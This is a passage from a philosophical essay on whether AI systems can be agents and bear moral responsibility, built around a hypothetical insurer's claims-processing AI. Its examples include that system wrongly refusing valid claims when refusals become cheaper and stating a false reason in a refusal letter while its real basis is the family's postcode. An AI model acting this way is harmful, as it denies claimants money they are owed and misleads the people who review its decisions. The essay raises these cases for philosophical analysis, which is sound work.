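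*Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs* (2022) defines an agent without reference to its origins. A system qualifies if an observer can consistently interpret its current internal states as beliefs in a POMDP, a mathematical model of decisions made with incomplete information. The difficulty is that even a machine with no outputs can qualify, with "actions" that exist only in the interpretation.

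### Training and deployment

For software that learns, this test can give different results in training and deployment. Suppose the insurer trained the fraud-scoring software at stage 2 once and then stopped updating it. Until now, a high score has sent a claim to an investigator, but from Monday, because of a mix-up in the payments office, it will send the claimant a cheque. A clerk who wanted to prevent fraud and heard about this would start giving suspicious claims low scores. The software will keep scoring them as before, so in deployment it is not an agent by this test.

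The training process does adapt, but to the labels that staff gave to past claims rather than to fraud itself. It adjusts the model until its scores match those labels. Different labels would have produced a different model, and training would match the labels just as closely if they were wrong. Only the staff would respond to the cheques, and they can correct the payments, retrain the model or scrap it. In this case the score is a tool under both the causal test and the customary view.

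Stage 4 is a harder case, in which the insurer builds its AI agent on a language model whose internal numbers also stay fixed in deployment. Kenton and colleagues say that a policy learned in training will not generally be an agent once it is frozen, because it can't adapt to a change in what its actions do. But this system can read about such changes. If it receives a notice that the insurer's email has failed and claimants can send documents only through a web portal, it may start directing them there.

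Kenton and colleagues count people as agents because people usually adapt when told that the consequences of their actions have changed. If an AI system also adapts when told, it should count as an agent too, whether or not its weights change. One could object that the system's policy hasn't changed, because a single fixed rule covers everything it might ever read, including the notice. But one could also describe a person as following one enormous rule that leads from everything she has ever experienced to what she does next.

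One sensible response is weak evidence of agency, because a programmer might have written a rule to use the portal whenever email fails. A better test would vary the consequences of an action in ways that nobody had prepared for. The insurer could tell the system that sending a surveyor early now makes repairs more expensive, then that it makes them cheaper, and finally that it makes no difference. A system that aims at low costs should stop sending surveyors early, then start again, and finally stop taking the timing into account. If it did this reliably across many such changes, it would be acting towards a goal in deployment, and we could literally call it an agent.

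### Does agency depend on who is looking?

Even the causal test leaves the observer some choices. Kenton and colleagues point out that their procedure classifies things relative to the variables in the model. If the experimenter's model left out the cheese, the mouse's position would look like its goal. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, turn this into a general argument. They start from four properties that a system must have to be an agent, and argue that each of them depends on a prior choice:

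- A boundary between the system and its surroundings. The physicist Niels Bohr gave the example of a person holding a stick, which an observer may treat as part of the person or as part of the world.
- Being the source of its own actions. A wall that a wrecking ball knocks over isn't the source of its fall, but in less obvious cases the answer depends on which causes the observer puts in the model.
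- Having a goal. A broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20°C can pass for a device with exactly that goal. One could even say that a rock has the goal of convincing everybody that it is a rock.
- Adapting. A program that follows a fixed rule gives different outputs for different inputs. An observer may call that adapting, or may say that the program never adapts because the rule stays the same.

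Abel and colleagues call a set of these four choices a reference frame, and they describe the choices as arbitrary. They conclude that agency depends on the frame because each property does. Their argument is philosophical rather than a formal proof.

Agency isn't unreal just because it depends on a reference frame. In physics, where the phrase comes from, a passenger can be at rest relative to a train and moving at 200 km/h relative to the platform, and both speeds are real. The comparison is imperfect because physics has exact rules for converting measurements between frames, and Abel and colleagues don't yet have such rules for agency. But it does show that something can depend on a frame and still be a matter of fact once the frame is fixed, as it is a matter of fact whether the mouse changes direction when the cheese moves.

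The argument also doesn't show that the choice is arbitrary. Every verdict about agency may need some prior choice, but some choices may be better than others. Assuming that a mouse wants cheese helps us predict where it will go after the cheese has moved, whereas assuming that a rock wants to be a rock adds nothing to what we can predict from physics. Abel and colleagues mention one principle for choosing, from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who suggests treating something as an agent when it is useful to do so. The philosopher Christian List has a related test, on which an intentional agent is something whose behaviour is best explained by treating it as one. Abel and colleagues leave open which principle is right.

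The frame causes trouble for responsibility because it leaves the agent's boundary unclear. At stage 5, the agent might be the language model alone, the model with its memory and budget, or the whole claims department with its staff, and each is a different target for blame. The purpose of the question can narrow the options. An investigator who wants to know whether the system could have learned from last month's wrongful refusals has to include the memory, because the model alone would not have retained anything from them. Whether to include the staff as well is as much a question about companies as about software.

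### Scales of autonomy

Engineers and policy researchers usually grade systems instead of sorting them into agents and tools. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) adapts the levels used for self-driving cars into a scale that starts with a system that can carry out a single automated task. It also notes that the field has no standard way to measure autonomy. The difficulty shows in *Measuring AI agent autonomy* (2025), which sets several existing scales side by side. At level 4:

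- a car handles its own failures without falling back on the driver;
- a medical robot makes decisions while a person oversees it;
- an AI system on a scale of human oversight acts first and informs a person afterwards;
- an AI system on a scale from the evaluation group METR completes tasks that take about a day.

These are four different achievements. A system could work for a day on a research problem and still need permission for every step that affects anyone. *Measuring AI agent autonomy* proposes scoring systems by inspecting their code, whereas for Floridi, a system may no longer count as an agent once someone reads its code.

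Some newer scales separate what a system can do from what people let it do. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, define five levels by the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. They treat the level as a design decision independent of the system's capability. In the claims system, the clerk is an approver at stage 3 but at most an observer at stage 4 for claims under £2,000, even if the program is the same. *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026) goes further and grades capability and permitted autonomy separately. An organisation first assesses a system's perception, reasoning, planning, action and adaptation, then uses the result to inform, but not determine, how much autonomy to allow.

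An investigator can use scales like Feng's to see how much control people kept, which matters for judging those people. *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025) focuses on this control and argues that people cede more of it as systems become more autonomous. But an investigator can learn little about the system itself from a high level of permitted autonomy. An insurer could let its stage 1 rules settle every claim without review, and the user would be only an observer even though the program is very simple.

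A measure of goal-directedness comes closer to agency. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) compares a system's actual performance with what it would achieve by choosing at random and with what it could achieve by making full use of its abilities:

goal-directedness = (actual − random) / (full use − random)

Suppose random choices would settle 20 claims in 100 correctly, the system's skills at reading and arithmetic would allow 80, and it settles 65. Its score is (65 − 20)/(80 − 20), or 0.75. A system with weak arithmetic can still score 1 if it does everything its arithmetic allows, so the measure distinguishes pursuing a goal from being skilled at the task. It takes the goal as given, and a high score does not show where the goal came from. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) adds a test of whether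 researchers can read a goal's location and a plan for reaching it from a model's internal activity as the model moves around a grid.

### Stricter definitions

All these approaches count fairly simple systems as agents to some degree, but others would reserve the word for much more advanced systems. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) describes a five-level scale that uses the name "agent" only for the top level, fully autonomous AI, and notes that most AI agents would not qualify. *A Mathematical Formalization of Self-Determining Agency* (2026) distinguishes four levels of agency and notes that philosophers who discuss morality and free will typically mean the fourth. People who argue about whether software is an agent may therefore be talking about different levels.

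*Agency and Architectural Limits* (2026) argues that an agent must be governed by norms. A recording played in court can produce the same words as a witness, but only the witness has a duty to tell the truth. On this view, a system that refuses harmful requests and gives sound reasons may still be only a more complicated recording. The comparison is unfair in one respect, because a language model, unlike a recording, can answer new questions. The paper argues more convincingly that such a system stops resembling a norm-governed agent when the situation is unfamiliar, when someone deliberately puts it under pressure, or when its objectives conflict. How often this happens is an empirical question, and people also fail under pressure.

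A definition of "agent" this strict includes part of what responsibility requires. It would probably exclude lions and toddlers, leaving no ordinary word for what they have and a postbox lacks. It is clearer to count the mouse as an agent and ask separately what more a responsible agent needs.

### Why the mouse is not to blame

The mouse clearly passes the causal test, but nobody would blame it for taking the cheese. The test detects sensitivity to consequences of any kind, including cheese or the cost of repairs. Passing still matters, because it helps people predict how a system will react when they change its incentives, and because something that does not act cannot deserve blame for its actions.

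Suppose the stage 4 system refuses more claims when the insurer makes appeals harder, because refusals now cost less. It has adapted to the consequences of its actions, so it is an agent by Kenton and colleagues' test. A human claims handler who did the same would deserve blame, because she could have seen that the families were still owed their money and that this was a reason to pay them. The test does not show that the software could treat the debt as a reason to pay.

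The insurer could change the test to look for this. It could keep the cost of refusing the same, vary how much a refusal would hurt the family or whether the policy covers the damage, and check whether the system's decisions change in response. Even then, passing might show only that the system's designers had chosen a kinder goal. Floridi's hospital thermostat, for example, adjusts the heating to the patients' well-being without being aware of them.

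## What abilities does moral responsibility require?

A nurse can deserve praise for keeping her patients warm, but a thermostat cannot. Philosophers usually explain this difference with two conditions for moral responsibility, control and knowledge. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Empirical Approaches to Moral Responsibility*, coercion can undermine the control condition, and ignorance the knowledge condition. Theorists disagree about how much control and knowledge an agent needs. The more they require, the harder it would be for a machine to qualify as morally responsible.

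### Knowing what one is doing

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018) explains the knowledge condition with an accident in a gym. John presses a button on the wall, which starts a treadmill while Mary is standing on it. She falls and breaks her arm. To be to blame, John may need to be aware of four things:

- What he is doing. If he took the button for a light switch, he may have an excuse.
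- Its moral significance. Some philosophers think he must believe that pressing the button is wrong. Others think he only needs to be aware of what makes it wrong, which is that it will hurt Mary.
- Its consequences. Some require him to foresee a broken arm in particular, and others only that somebody might get hurt.
- The alternatives. He may need to believe that he could have left the button alone.

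The dispute about moral significance matters most for machines. At stage 4, the claims system might represent the fact that a refusal will leave a family without a kitchen, without representing that this counts against refusing. The system could meet this part of the condition if awareness of the harm is enough, but if John has to think of his action as wrong, the system would need moral concepts, which Semler also requires.

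The epistemic condition on moral responsibility probably requires something weaker than knowledge. A man who poisons his wife with arsenic is no less to blame if he bought it from a notorious liar and had no good reason to think it was real. He believed correctly that it was arsenic, and that seems to be enough. So showing that software never really knows anything would not settle whether it can be morally responsible, although it would still need something like beliefs.

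Ignorance isn't always an excuse. If John ignored a sign saying what the button did, he may be to blame for not knowing. Some philosophers reply that he is to blame for his ignorance only if he knew he was doing wrong when he ignored the sign, which would make blame much rarer than people suppose. Others disagree, because a babysitter who forgets about a child's allergy and serves the wrong food still seems to be at fault.

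Suppose the claims system refuses a claim without opening the family's photographs. It could be at fault for not knowing what they show only if it could already deserve blame for not opening them. Culpable ignorance therefore can't turn a tool into a responsible agent, though it can add to what a responsible agent is responsible for.

### Could it have done otherwise?

An agent that knows an action is wrong may be unable to do anything about it. *Beyond Personhood* (2024) argues that an AI system may likewise represent complex moral judgements but lack the control to act on them. At stage 3, for example, the software could recommend paying a family, but the clerk would decide whether to pay.

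People seem to control an action if they could have acted differently. On one old proposal, they could have acted differently if they would have, had they chosen to. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a standard counterexample, a person with an overwhelming compulsion. Someone who can't stop washing his hands might well stop if he chose to, so he passes this test, but he lacks control because the compulsion prevents him from making that choice.

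In 1969 Harry Frankfurt argued that responsibility doesn't require the ability to do otherwise. Imagine Jones is thinking of stealing a car. Black wants him to steal it, and can interfere with Jones's thinking if he shows any sign of backing out. Jones steals the car for reasons of his own, so Black does nothing. Jones could not have avoided stealing the car, yet he seems as guilty as any other thief.

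Critics ask how Black could know what Jones was about to do. If earlier events had already determined Jones's choice, people who think determinism rules out responsibility will deny that he is responsible. If they hadn't, he may have had an alternative. Frankfurt later said that he mainly wanted to draw attention to the actual causes of an action, and the example does this well even if the critics are right. Jones is guilty because of why he stole the car, which Black's plans did not affect.

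### Responding to reasons

The most influential account of these causes is Fischer and Ravizza's *Moral Responsibility for Actions* (2012), a chapter of a book first published in 1998. They think responsibility requires "guidance control", which an agent has when the action comes from a mechanism that is the agent's own and responds to reasons. A mechanism is the process that leads to the action, such as ordinary deliberation.

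They focus on the mechanism because of cases like Jones's. Jones himself would have stolen the car whatever reasons he had not to, because Black would have made sure of it. But his ordinary deliberation, without Black's interference, might have responded to a good reason to stop, such as a police officer standing beside the car. If hypnosis had made him steal it, the officer's presence would have made no difference.

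Fischer and Ravizza then ask how responsive the mechanism has to be. It can't have to respond to every sufficient reason, because ordinary wrongdoers ignore good reasons and would all escape blame. Responding to just one is too little. Imagine someone who would refuse to pay $1,000 for a basketball ticket but would happily pay $2,000. She responds to a price, but in a way that makes no sense. Fischer and Ravizza settle on "moderate" responsiveness, which has two parts:

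- Recognising reasons. The agent must do this in an intelligible pattern. If $1,000 is too much for a ticket, so is $2,000. Some of the reasons it recognises must also be moral ones.
- Acting on reasons. Here the agent only has to act on some sufficient reason to do otherwise. Fischer and Ravizza argue that a mechanism that can react to one incentive can react to any.

Suppose a person who handles claims refuses valid ones from families to meet a target, but would stop if her manager were watching. On this account, the fact that she would stop for her manager shows that she is able to stop, so she can be to blame for not stopping for the families' sake.

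Young children and people acting under compulsion lack different parts of the ability to recognise reasons and act on them. A toddler mainly has trouble recognising reasons. He may stop hitting his brother if offered a biscuit, but he barely grasps that his brother's pain is a reason to stop. A woman who can't stop washing her hands may understand every reason to stop, including the state of her skin, but fail to act on them.

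The claim that reacting to one incentive shows an ability to react to any is the weakest part of the account. A woman with a severe fear of flying might board a plane to escape a war, but this doesn't show that she could have boarded one for her sister's wedding. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that critics have objected to the gap between what Fischer and Ravizza require for recognising reasons and for acting on them. A more plausible account would require an agent to act on a fair range of the reasons it recognises.

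The stage 4 system could fail in several ways. It might reverse a refusal when the family sends a plumber's report, but not when they send the same report with photographs of the burst pipe, which would be as senseless as the ticket buyer's pattern. Or it might handle evidence perfectly but never treat the family's hardship, or the fact that the insurer owes them money, as a reason for anything.

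It might also list every moral objection to a refusal and then refuse anyway. Philosophers have long argued about a similar human case, the psychopath who can say what morality requires but doesn't care. If he really understands it, he may be responsible for at least some of what he does. Many think his understanding is too shallow for that. Fluent moral language is weak evidence of understanding in either case.

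The mechanism must also be the agent's own, and for Fischer and Ravizza this depends on its history. They think people come to own their ways of deciding by learning to see themselves as the source of what they do, and as fair targets for other people's reactions to it. Ownership is harder to establish for something that others designed.

Gudmunsen (2023), in *Artificial Moral Agency*, raises the related problem that an artificial system could in principle respond to moral reasons and still not be responsible, because it relies on moral deference, or taking someone else's word for what is right. The claims system might pay families in hardship faster only because staff had listed hardship as a priority. A new clerk might follow the same list, but she could also come to think it was unfair and say so.

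### Being a fit target of resentment

The idea of a fair target comes from P. F. Strawson's *Freedom and Resentment* (1962). If someone treads on my hand by accident while trying to help me, it may hurt as much as if he did it out of contempt, but I will resent the contempt far more. Resentment and gratitude are responses to the good will, ill will or indifference that others show us. They also express a demand that others treat us with some regard. On Strawson's view, a responsible agent is one to whom people can properly address this demand.

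Strawson was arguing partly against philosophers who justified blame by its useful effects. J. J. C. Smart, for example, thought that holding people responsible for something means supposing that they would not have done it if they'd had a motive not to. Many dogs would meet this condition, and so would the stage 4 system if it refused fewer claims whenever refusals became more expensive. Such views treat blame as a way of steering behaviour, and Strawson thought they left out something vital.

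"He didn't know" and "He was pushed" are reasons not to resent a particular injury, because they show that it involved no ill will. People can still resent him for other injuries. "He's only a child" and "That's purely compulsive behaviour" suggest instead that the usual demand for goodwill doesn't fully apply to him. People then tend to take what Strawson calls the objective attitude, and think about how to manage, treat or train him. They can talk to him and even negotiate with him, but they can't reason with him.

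Engineers take the objective attitude to the claims system. When it wrongly refuses to pay for the flooded kitchen, they look for the fault and retrain it. The family may be furious with it, but people also get furious with printers, so their anger doesn't show that the system is responsible. Its ability to haggle over a settlement doesn't show this either, since Strawson allows that people can negotiate with someone they don't regard as responsible.

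Parents treat a small child partly as someone to train and partly as someone who can answer for what she did, and the balance gradually shifts toward the latter as she grows up. Strawson describes the early exchanges as rehearsals that slowly become real.

Later philosophers have asked what the target of such a demand must be able to do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes several answers. Gary Watson argues that a moral demand makes sense only if its target can understand it. R. Jay Wallace adds that the target must be able to take part in an exchange of criticism and justification. Michael McKenna compares holding someone responsible to a conversation in which a person acts, others respond with blame, and the person then offers an account or an apology.

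Suppose the family complains that the system refused their claim without opening their photographs. A human handler could deny it, explain herself or admit the mistake. The system could write an apology, but the apology would be empty unless it affected what the system did next. The system would have to look at the photographs, pay if they showed a burst pipe, and stop skipping photographs in other families' claims. Even a program that followed fixed rules could reopen a file whenever a complaint arrived, so the system would also have to distinguish good complaints from bad ones and give its reasons.

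Some philosophers doubt that blame requires so much understanding. Susan Wolf imagines JoJo, whose father, a sadistic dictator, raised him to be the same. She thinks his upbringing left him unable to see what is wrong with torturing his subjects, so it may be unfair to hold him responsible. T. M. Scanlon and Matthew Talbert, by contrast, think people can still blame someone like JoJo, as long as he can reason in general, because his actions express his judgement that his victims matter little. On this view, a machine wouldn't need to understand morality to be blamed. But its refusals would have to express its own judgement about the families, which may be just as hard to establish.

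### List's conditions for free will

Another way to exclude machines is to say that they have no free will. Tollon, in *Moral Agents or Mindless Machines?*, warns against resting the case on a special human freedom, since we would first have to settle whether people have it. List (2025), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, starts instead from the distinctions that courts and ordinary people already make, such as the one between a planned crime and harm caused by a sleepwalker. An agent has free will on this account if it meets three conditions:

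- Intentional agency: it acts towards goals on the basis of states such as beliefs and desires.
- Alternative possibilities: there is more than one thing it could do.
- Causal control: its beliefs, desires or intentions make the difference to what it does.

List therefore thinks that responsibility requires the ability to do otherwise, while Fischer and Ravizza think it doesn't. One example used against List is Martin Luther, who supposedly told the authorities "Here I stand; I can do no other" when they asked him to renounce his criticism of the Church. List thinks that Luther could have renounced it but wasn't prepared to abandon his values.

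List argues that a deterministic program may still have alternatives, depending on how it is described. If the description covers every operation in the machine, the program can do only one thing next from a given state. A description of the system's beliefs and goals leaves out most of that detail and may be compatible with several next steps. One could object that the extra possibilities come only from ignoring the detail, but that objection would also apply to people, whose brains might be deterministic when described in enough detail.

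List would attribute free will to a system only where treating it as a chooser gives a clearly better explanation of what it does. A chess computer doesn't qualify, because people can describe it as choosing the move it likes best but can explain its moves equally well as the output of a fixed rule. The claims system at stage 1 fails for the same reason, while a system too complex to explain except as a chooser might qualify.

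For causal control, List uses the example of a committee member who raises his arm because he intends to vote yes. The intention is a "difference-making cause" of the action if two counterfactuals, or claims about what would have happened in other circumstances, are true:

1. If he did not have the intention, he would not raise his arm.
2. If he had the intention in other similar circumstances, he would also raise his arm.

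Suppose the stage 4 system refuses to pay for the flooded kitchen and gives as its reason in the letter that the water came from a slow leak, which the policy excludes. To find out whether a belief about a slow leak caused the refusal, the insurer could test the first counterfactual by adding a plumber's report of a burst pipe to a copy of the file. If the system drops the belief and pays, the counterfactual is probably true. If it drops the belief but still refuses, perhaps because of the family's postcode, the letter didn't give the real cause.

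To test the second, the insurer could leave the evidence of a slow leak in place and change details that shouldn't matter, such as the family's name or the order of the documents. The system should still refuse. The insurer would also need some sign of the belief other than the refusal, or the test would be circular. For instance, it could ask the system to list the repairs needed, since a slow leak and a burst pipe need different repairs.

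Passing both tests would not make the system responsible for the refusal. List treats free will as necessary but not sufficient for moral responsibility, which also requires a capacity for moral thought. Great apes plausibly have free will in this sense but largely lack that capacity. The system's belief about the leak could perfectly control its refusals even if moral reasons would never affect what it does.

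### Making commitments

Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, denies that today's language models have even the free will that responsibility requires. The argument concerns transformer-based models, which include most language models, and has five steps:

1. Moral responsibility requires an agent that makes commitments.
2. Such an agent needs intrinsic intentionality and the ability to take its actions as its own.
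3. This kind of agency is the free will that matters for responsibility.
4. Transformer-based models have neither intrinsic intentionality nor the ability to take their actions as their own.
5. They are therefore not morally responsible.

A state has intrinsic intentionality if it is about something for the one who has it, and not just for an observer. A thermometer's reading of 22°C is about the temperature only for the people who read it. If the reading is wrong, the thermometer is faulty, whereas a person who wrongly thinks there is a dog in the yard is mistaken. Commitment builds on intrinsic intentionality. Someone who makes a promise understands what she has bound herself to do, and can later recognise whether she kept it. Someone who hurts another person during an epileptic seizure has expressed no commitment.

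The title refers to how language models produce text. A model calculates a probability for each possible next token (a word or part of a word), and the software usually picks one at random according to those probabilities. Keshet is right that this random pick isn't a choice. If the claims system would have paid the family on another draw, they were simply unlucky. But the model might still make choices in another way. Operators can remove the randomness by always taking the most probable token, but that wouldn't settle whether the system acts for reasons.

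Much of Keshet's case for the fourth step describes how a language model works. The model turns one sequence of tokens into another by following learned statistical patterns, so, Keshet argues, it does not recognise reasons or endorse what it produces. On its own, this argument would exclude people too. Neurons fire according to their inputs and connections, with some randomness, and no single neuron recognises a reason or makes a promise. List quotes Daniel Dennett's remark that people are "made of mindless robots and nothing else". If describing neurons doesn't show that a person has no reasons, describing token probabilities doesn't show that a model has none.

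Keshet can avoid this result because the account allows intrinsic intentionality to be physical. But then being a mechanism doesn't disqualify the model. Brains must have something else that models lack, and Keshet suggests two possibilities.

The first is contact with the world. A model trained only on text can connect words only to other words, and models that also process images often rely too heavily on text. Brains differ from models in this respect, but the difference could shrink. A stage 5 system that estimates the cost of a repair, pays for it and then receives the bill gets at least some correction from the world. Keshet also describes training as learning to predict existing text, without sampling, but developers now commonly add reinforcement learning, in which the model generates its own answers and the training process rewards the better ones.

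The other is a unified point of view from which to endorse or disown one's actions. Keshet observes that in one context a model may generate the claim that people should keep their promises, and in another a justification for breaking them, without being able to reconcile the two. People also contradict themselves, but others can often hold them to what they said. Finding out whether a particular AI system can be held to its word in this way requires testing it, since its architecture alone doesn't settle the question.

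Suppose the claims system tells the family on Tuesday that it will pay if a plumber's report arrives by Friday. The report arrives on Thursday, just after the insurer has ordered spending cuts. If the system has no record of Tuesday's conversation, it can't treat the promise as binding. At stage 5 its memory could preserve the promise, but so could a diary. To be committed, the system would have to treat its promise as a reason to pay, weigh it against the order to cut spending, and recognise that not paying would break its word. An insurer could test for much of this by varying the promise and the pressure to save money. Keshet would still ask whether the promise meant anything to the system, which may depend on whether the system has any experiences.

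## Must a responsible agent be conscious?

Someone who breaks a promise may feel guilty, and the person she let down may feel hurt. Both people are phenomenally conscious, meaning there is something it is like for them to have these feelings. A mental state is access conscious, by contrast, if its content is available for reasoning, memory and action. At stage 5, the claims system can retrieve a plumber's report from its memory and use it in a decision, which is at least close to access consciousness. This doesn't settle whether reading the report feels like anything to the system.

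If responsibility requires phenomenal consciousness, a system without experiences could never deserve blame, however well it reasoned. The boundary could then be very sharp, because it may seem that a system either has experiences or has none, even though understanding comes in degrees.

### Why feeling might matter

A standard argument for this requirement comes from Himma, in *Artificial Agency, Consciousness, and the Criteria for Moral Agency*. By a moral agent, Himma means one that is accountable for its behaviour. Himma's requirements are versions of the control and knowledge conditions: the agent must choose its acts freely and know right from wrong. Knowing right from wrong takes four abilities:

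- forming and using moral concepts, such as "wrong" and "permissible";
- grasping basic principles, for instance that it is wrong to harm people on purpose unless they have done something to warrant it;
- spotting the facts that make a principle relevant, such as that someone is pointing a loaded gun at a person's head;
- applying the principles correctly to clear cases.

Himma concedes that none of these conditions explicitly includes consciousness, but thinks an agent must be conscious to meet any of them, because only a conscious being can deliberate and understand. On his view, accountability also requires consciousness, because it is rational to praise or punish only beings that can feel things like pride and shame.

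The claim about deliberation needs more support. A program can spot a loaded gun in a photograph, and it isn't obvious why it would need conscious experience to work out that nobody should fire the gun. Véliz (2021), in *Moral zombies*, tries to explain why. In philosophy, a zombie is an imaginary being that behaves exactly like a person but feels nothing. Véliz's moral zombies give to charity, betray their friends and apologise, all without compassion or guilt. They can do good and harm, but so can hurricanes, which aren't moral agents. Véliz argues that moral zombies couldn't be moral agents either.

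Véliz thinks that a being that can't feel can't act for moral reasons, because "entities that do not feel cannot value" and acting for moral reasons requires valuing something. Suppose a woman asks a zombie to get off her foot because it hurts, and the zombie moves. Véliz doubts that it has responded to her reason, since it has never felt pain and doesn't know what she is complaining about. Véliz thinks we need some experience of pain and pleasure to understand what our actions do to others, and to care. We don't need to have felt every kind of pain, since someone who has never given birth can sympathise with a woman in labour. But for a machine that has never felt any pain or pleasure, "values" would be items on a list with numbers showing their weight.

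Véliz also points out that a killer robot can't become a pacifist, and that software that finds poor people to target with adverts for expensive, low-quality colleges can't resign in disgust. These examples don't show that feeling is necessary, because a zombie behaves just as a person would and so could do both. The case against zombies as responsible agents has to rest on the claim about valuing.

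### Four capacities without feeling

In *Moral Agency without Consciousness*, Semler (2025) imagines engineers who can give a robot any sophisticated ability except consciousness. Semler argues that they could still build a moral agent, and goes through four capacities it would need.

To act intentionally, the robot needs beliefs, desires and intentions. There is nothing it is like to believe that Switzerland is a country, even though Kaitlyn acts on that belief when she takes her passport to Zurich. Thea can want a marker to write on a whiteboard without feeling any longing for it. Some philosophers tie desire to pleasure, but Semler replies that if satisfying a desire causes pleasure, the pleasure must be separate from the desire.

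Kaitlyn and Thea are both conscious, though, and an opponent could say that Kaitlyn's unfelt belief counts as a belief only because she can bring it to mind. Semler's better argument is that the leading theories define belief by what it represents, the behaviour it explains, or its causes and effects, without mentioning feeling.

Moral concepts look harder to separate from experience because many of them concern suffering, but we can apply the concept of pain to somebody else without feeling pain ourselves. A robot could know that people in pain want it to stop, that causing pain is bad, and how pain affects what people do. The philosopher Raffaele Rodogno objects that nobody can grasp "morally wrong" without moral emotions, just as a blind woman with a device for identifying light frequencies couldn't fully grasp "red". Semler thinks the woman would still have the concept of red. She could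 learn that blue calms people, and guess that red suggests anger because fire and blood are red.

Semler divides responsiveness to moral reasons into noticing what is morally relevant, treating it as a reason, and changing one's decision accordingly. In Semler's example, Aleks can take a short way home that will injure a bystander or a longer way that will injure no one. He might notice the injury without counting it against the short route, so noticing isn't enough. But he could do all three without feeling anything. Véliz says that an agent must feel the pull of a reason. Semler answers that people sometimes decide with detachment, or against their feelings. If we learned that feelings had played no part in a long series of someone's careful moral decisions, we wouldn't conclude that she had been unresponsive to moral reasons.

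An agent that merely follows a moral rulebook lacks moral understanding. According to the philosopher Alison Hills, someone with moral understanding can follow an explanation of why something is wrong, give one in their own words, and draw the right conclusion in similar cases. None of these abilities obviously requires conscious experience. Semler adds that personal experience often contributes less to moral understanding than we suppose. Having been sad doesn't tell someone what depression is like. Nobody knows what suffering is like for an octopus, yet we can understand why it is wrong to make one suffer.

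Véliz's view survives these examples, because Mel and everyone who worries about octopuses have felt some pain. Semler admits this, and also that the argument is partly speculative, since no existing being has moral understanding without consciousness. Semler falls back on arguing that the other side has the burden of explaining how a little experience turns knowledge into understanding. Every uncontroversial example of a responsible agent is conscious, which helps Véliz somewhat. But these agents also share features that responsibility doesn't require, such as having a liver, so the pattern alone doesn't show that consciousness is necessary.

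### Knowing and caring

Semler seems right that a being without feelings could have the information it needs to make moral decisions. Véliz's point about caring is stronger, because a system that uses this information correctly may still not care about the people affected. For example, the claims system might read that a baby is sleeping in a damp room and move the family's claim to the front of the queue, even if the baby doesn't matter to it.

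Semler replies that people sometimes help others because it is right, whether or not they expect to enjoy it, so moral motivation doesn't have to come from anticipated feelings. A robot could simply desire that other people do well. It might even have fewer selfish desires than we do, because it would get no enjoyment from satisfying them. Véliz, who follows Hume in thinking that beliefs can't move us to act morally without sentiment, would deny that these are real desires.

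In *Artificial Persons*, Howells-Whitaker and Lazar (2026) offer a way to describe commitment without mentioning feelings. They ask who counts as a person in John Rawls's political philosophy, where a citizen must act from principles of justice and not merely in line with them. They think what matters is whether a citizen would reliably obey these principles even when cheating would benefit them, rather than only when obeying suits them, however it feels. Researchers could test an AI system for this reliability by comparing its choices when fairness benefits it with its choices when fairness disadvantages it.

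An agent's reliability has to come from its own weighing of reasons. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar allow that software which monitors a system and blocks forbidden actions could help supply the commitment, but such software is like a speed limiter on a lorry. The lorry keeps to the limit on every road, and its driver deserves no credit for respecting the law. A claims system would look much more as if it cared about the baby if it noticed hardships that nobody had listed, spent part of its budget on relieving them, and did the same when nobody was checking. Véliz would still say something was missing, and no further behaviour could prove her wrong.

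One could also object that Semler's standard for moral agency is too weak because only conscious actions are truly moral. Semler asks what makes conscious actions special, and warns that this view might exclude much of what people do without thinking. Hatcher, in *Blameworthiness, Control, and Consciousness*, accepts a restriction of this kind, arguing that we can be to blame only for responding to a reason we are conscious of. Hatcher begins with Ken Parks, a Canadian who drove to his mother-in-law's house one night in 1987 and killed her. A jury acquitted him because he had apparently been sleepwalking.

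Cases like Parks's suggest that responsibility requires consciousness, but they don't show which kind. A sleepwalker may feel little, but he also can't use what he knows to stop himself, and that lack of access consciousness would be enough to explain the difference between him and a murderer. Rousse, in *Toward Criteria for Artificial Self-Consciousness*, distinguishes experience from reflective self-consciousness, a unified standpoint from which someone can take a position, evaluate it and revise it for reasons. A newborn presumably has experiences but no such standpoint, and nobody blames newborns. Experience is therefore not sufficient for responsibility, but it remains open whether a being could have such a standpoint without experience.

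### A limited moral agency

Formosa, Hipólito and Montefiore (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and the Relationship between Agency, Autonomy, and Moral Patiency*, deny that current AI systems are agents, but allow that a future one might be a limited kind of moral agent without being conscious. They count a bacterium as an agent because it keeps adjusting to its surroundings in order to survive. They exclude AI systems because designers fixed the systems' objectives in advance. This is stricter than the causal test, which a system can pass regardless of who set its goals. It may also be unfair, since evolution fixed the bacterium's objectives and they still count it as an agent.

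Formosa and colleagues give the example of a toaster with a warning light, which isn't a moral agent even if its designer added the light to prevent burns. An imaginary toaster that turned on its light because it had worked out that it ought to warn people would come closer. To count as even a limited moral agent, a system would have to identify and weigh moral considerations across many kinds of new situations. Formosa and colleagues suggest that engineers might build such a system by letting it learn from experience while ethical principles guide its learning.

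They say they are exploring this possibility, not defending it. They also don't argue that such a system would deserve blame, so their limited moral agent may be weaker than a responsible agent. They suggest that we can have moral duties only to conscious beings, so the system might have duties to us while we had none to it. Semler argues in *Moral Agents Unlike Us* that such differences in moral status and feeling are grounds for leaving some decisions to people, even if a nonconscious machine met all the standard criteria for moral agency.

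### Punishing something that cannot suffer

Sparrow thought that it made no sense to punish an autonomous bomber. Bernáth (2021), in *Can Autonomous Agents Without Phenomenal Consciousness Be Morally Responsible?*, extends this to blame in general:

1. An agent is responsible only if it could, in principle, be an appropriate target of blame.
2. Blame is a mild form of punishment, or at least goes with a readiness to punish, and it aims to make the wrongdoer feel guilt or shame.
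3. Nobody can punish a being that feels nothing, even mildly.
4. Such a being therefore can't be responsible.

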